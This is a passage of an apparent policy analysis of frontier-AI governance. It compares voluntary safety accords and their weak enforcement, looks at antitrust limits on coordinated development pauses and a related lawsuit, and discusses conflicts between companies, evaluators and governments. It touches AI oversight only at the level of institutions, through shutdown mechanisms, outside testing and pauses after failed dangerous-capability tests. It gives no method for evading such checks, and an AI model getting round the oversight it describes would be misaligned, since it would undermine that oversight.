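| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, regular meetings | Each company, with its auditor |
| Paris declaration | Disclosure, some outside testing, means of shutdown | Each company, and national authorities where they have set standards |

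None of the three gives anyone the power to stop a member's model. Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all of them. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and Microsoft did not sign at the White House.

A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment, examines the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and they use "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards and best practices. By law, an agreement that CFIUS negotiates with a company must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord by itself meets none of these requirements, although an auditor with good access could make some of its promises verifiable.

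Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors of AI companies to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* in The News International. That would matter most when an auditor finds a problem and the company disagrees.

The Paris text is more specific about what developers must do. They must disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and their shutdown mechanisms must cover operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Internal use is an important addition because a model can cause harm before its release. But the shutdown requirement excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded, and developers must support external evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

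Critics focus on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that the declaration contained what was needed but would never work unless regulators followed it up. The French safety group CeSIA also said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points to the lack of shared limits on risk.

Governments could enforce one part of the declaration, its signatories' commitment to follow national authorities' safety standards, by passing those standards into law and punishing companies that break them. Until a government does so, the commitment adds little to companies' existing legal obligations.

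### What competitors may agree about pace

American antitrust law lets an AI company slow development on its own. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company's independent decision is not an agreement, even if its rivals make the same one. Competitors risk breaking the law when they agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

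Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay models because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

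In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to delay a technology would differ because that technology might harm the public, while cleaner exhaust would have protected it. A court would have to decide whether that difference was enough to make the agreement lawful, and it would need evidence that the delay reduced a real danger.

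Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over the September statements, accusing them of publicly agreeing to slow development together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own words, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A public statement of support does not prove an agreement, and the later delays have looked more like separate decisions. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talk about joint pauses.

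The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration suspects that the companies want to keep newcomers out, and it dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Miller argues that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing information about a security flaw or a test method doesn't restrict anyone's output. Under a law on joint research, companies that notify the government of a project can limit their liability to actual damages, and courts must weigh the project's benefits as well as its harms. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would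 challenge a plan, and they may lobby together for legislation.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett show how the legal risk depends on who decides to pause. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work until they have adequate precautions. The pause could be voluntary, with only public pressure behind it, or the companies could agree on it in advance. A single auditor could test every company's models under an agreement that all the companies would pause if one model failed. The law could also require the pause, so the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Alaga and Schuett expect competition law to be a particular obstacle to the versions that depend on agreement.

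Amodei has moved towards supporting legal requirements. His November essay calls for compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. He would also give regulators the power to block releases or training runs. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic now waits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the head of the leading AI company should decide how fast its competitors develop AI. Others fear that only rich companies could afford to comply with safety rules. That objection is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small developer almost as much as a large one, than against a waiting period for models that advance the frontier. A waiting period would barely affect a newcomer without such a model, and might even help it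 catch up.

The same rule would not bind Chinese developers. An American company that trained three frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time would lose 180 to 270 days, about as long as the lower estimates of the American lead. The real loss should be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Amodei would also restrict China's access to chips so that the wait used up less of the lead. Other critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

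### When a company's authorities disagree

A frontier company answers to several authorities with very different powers. Anthropic answers to many, particularly since it sold shares to the public on 19 November.

| Authority | Power over a new Anthropic model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's management | Decides whether to train and release it |
| Shareholders | Can sell their shares or press for an earlier release |
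| METR | Can inspect the company and publish its view, but not block the model |
| US government | Has no veto under the accord, but Congress could create one |
| Governments that signed in Paris | Can enforce their own laws in their own countries |
| Courts | Can penalise an unlawful agreement with rivals to delay it |

When these authorities only forbid things, the company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. If one regulator allows release after a month and another after three, waiting three months breaks neither rule. But the company may reject advice. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size. No rule obliged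 Anthropic to stop work until it and METR agreed.

The worst conflicts arise when one authority demands what another prohibits. An evaluator may ask employees for candid information that the company's confidentiality rules forbid them to give. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which could make an evaluator's access much less useful.

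Governments can put a company in the same position. The White House reportedly asked developers to keep unreleased models from British testers, although the developers had been cooperating with the British government. They would have had to offend one of the two governments, and their home government had more ways to hurt them. The accord creates a milder tension, because its signatories promised regular meetings on standards while a lawsuit accuses four companies of colluding. In those meetings, they can discuss how to test models but would be unwise to discuss when to release them.

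A company may also keep separate rules for separate authorities. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and maintains another as its own policy. That is sensible if the legal document is a minimum, but outsiders then need to know which framework governs a given decision.

Some of these conflicts would be easier to handle if companies and governments agreed beforehand which authority takes precedence. A written rule could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions. If an evaluator rejected a company's risk assessment, the model could stay unreleased until a named agency ruled, with a deadline to prevent the agency from blocking the release by doing nothing. Amodei's proposal would give American regulators roughly that power, but it would not settle disputes between countries.
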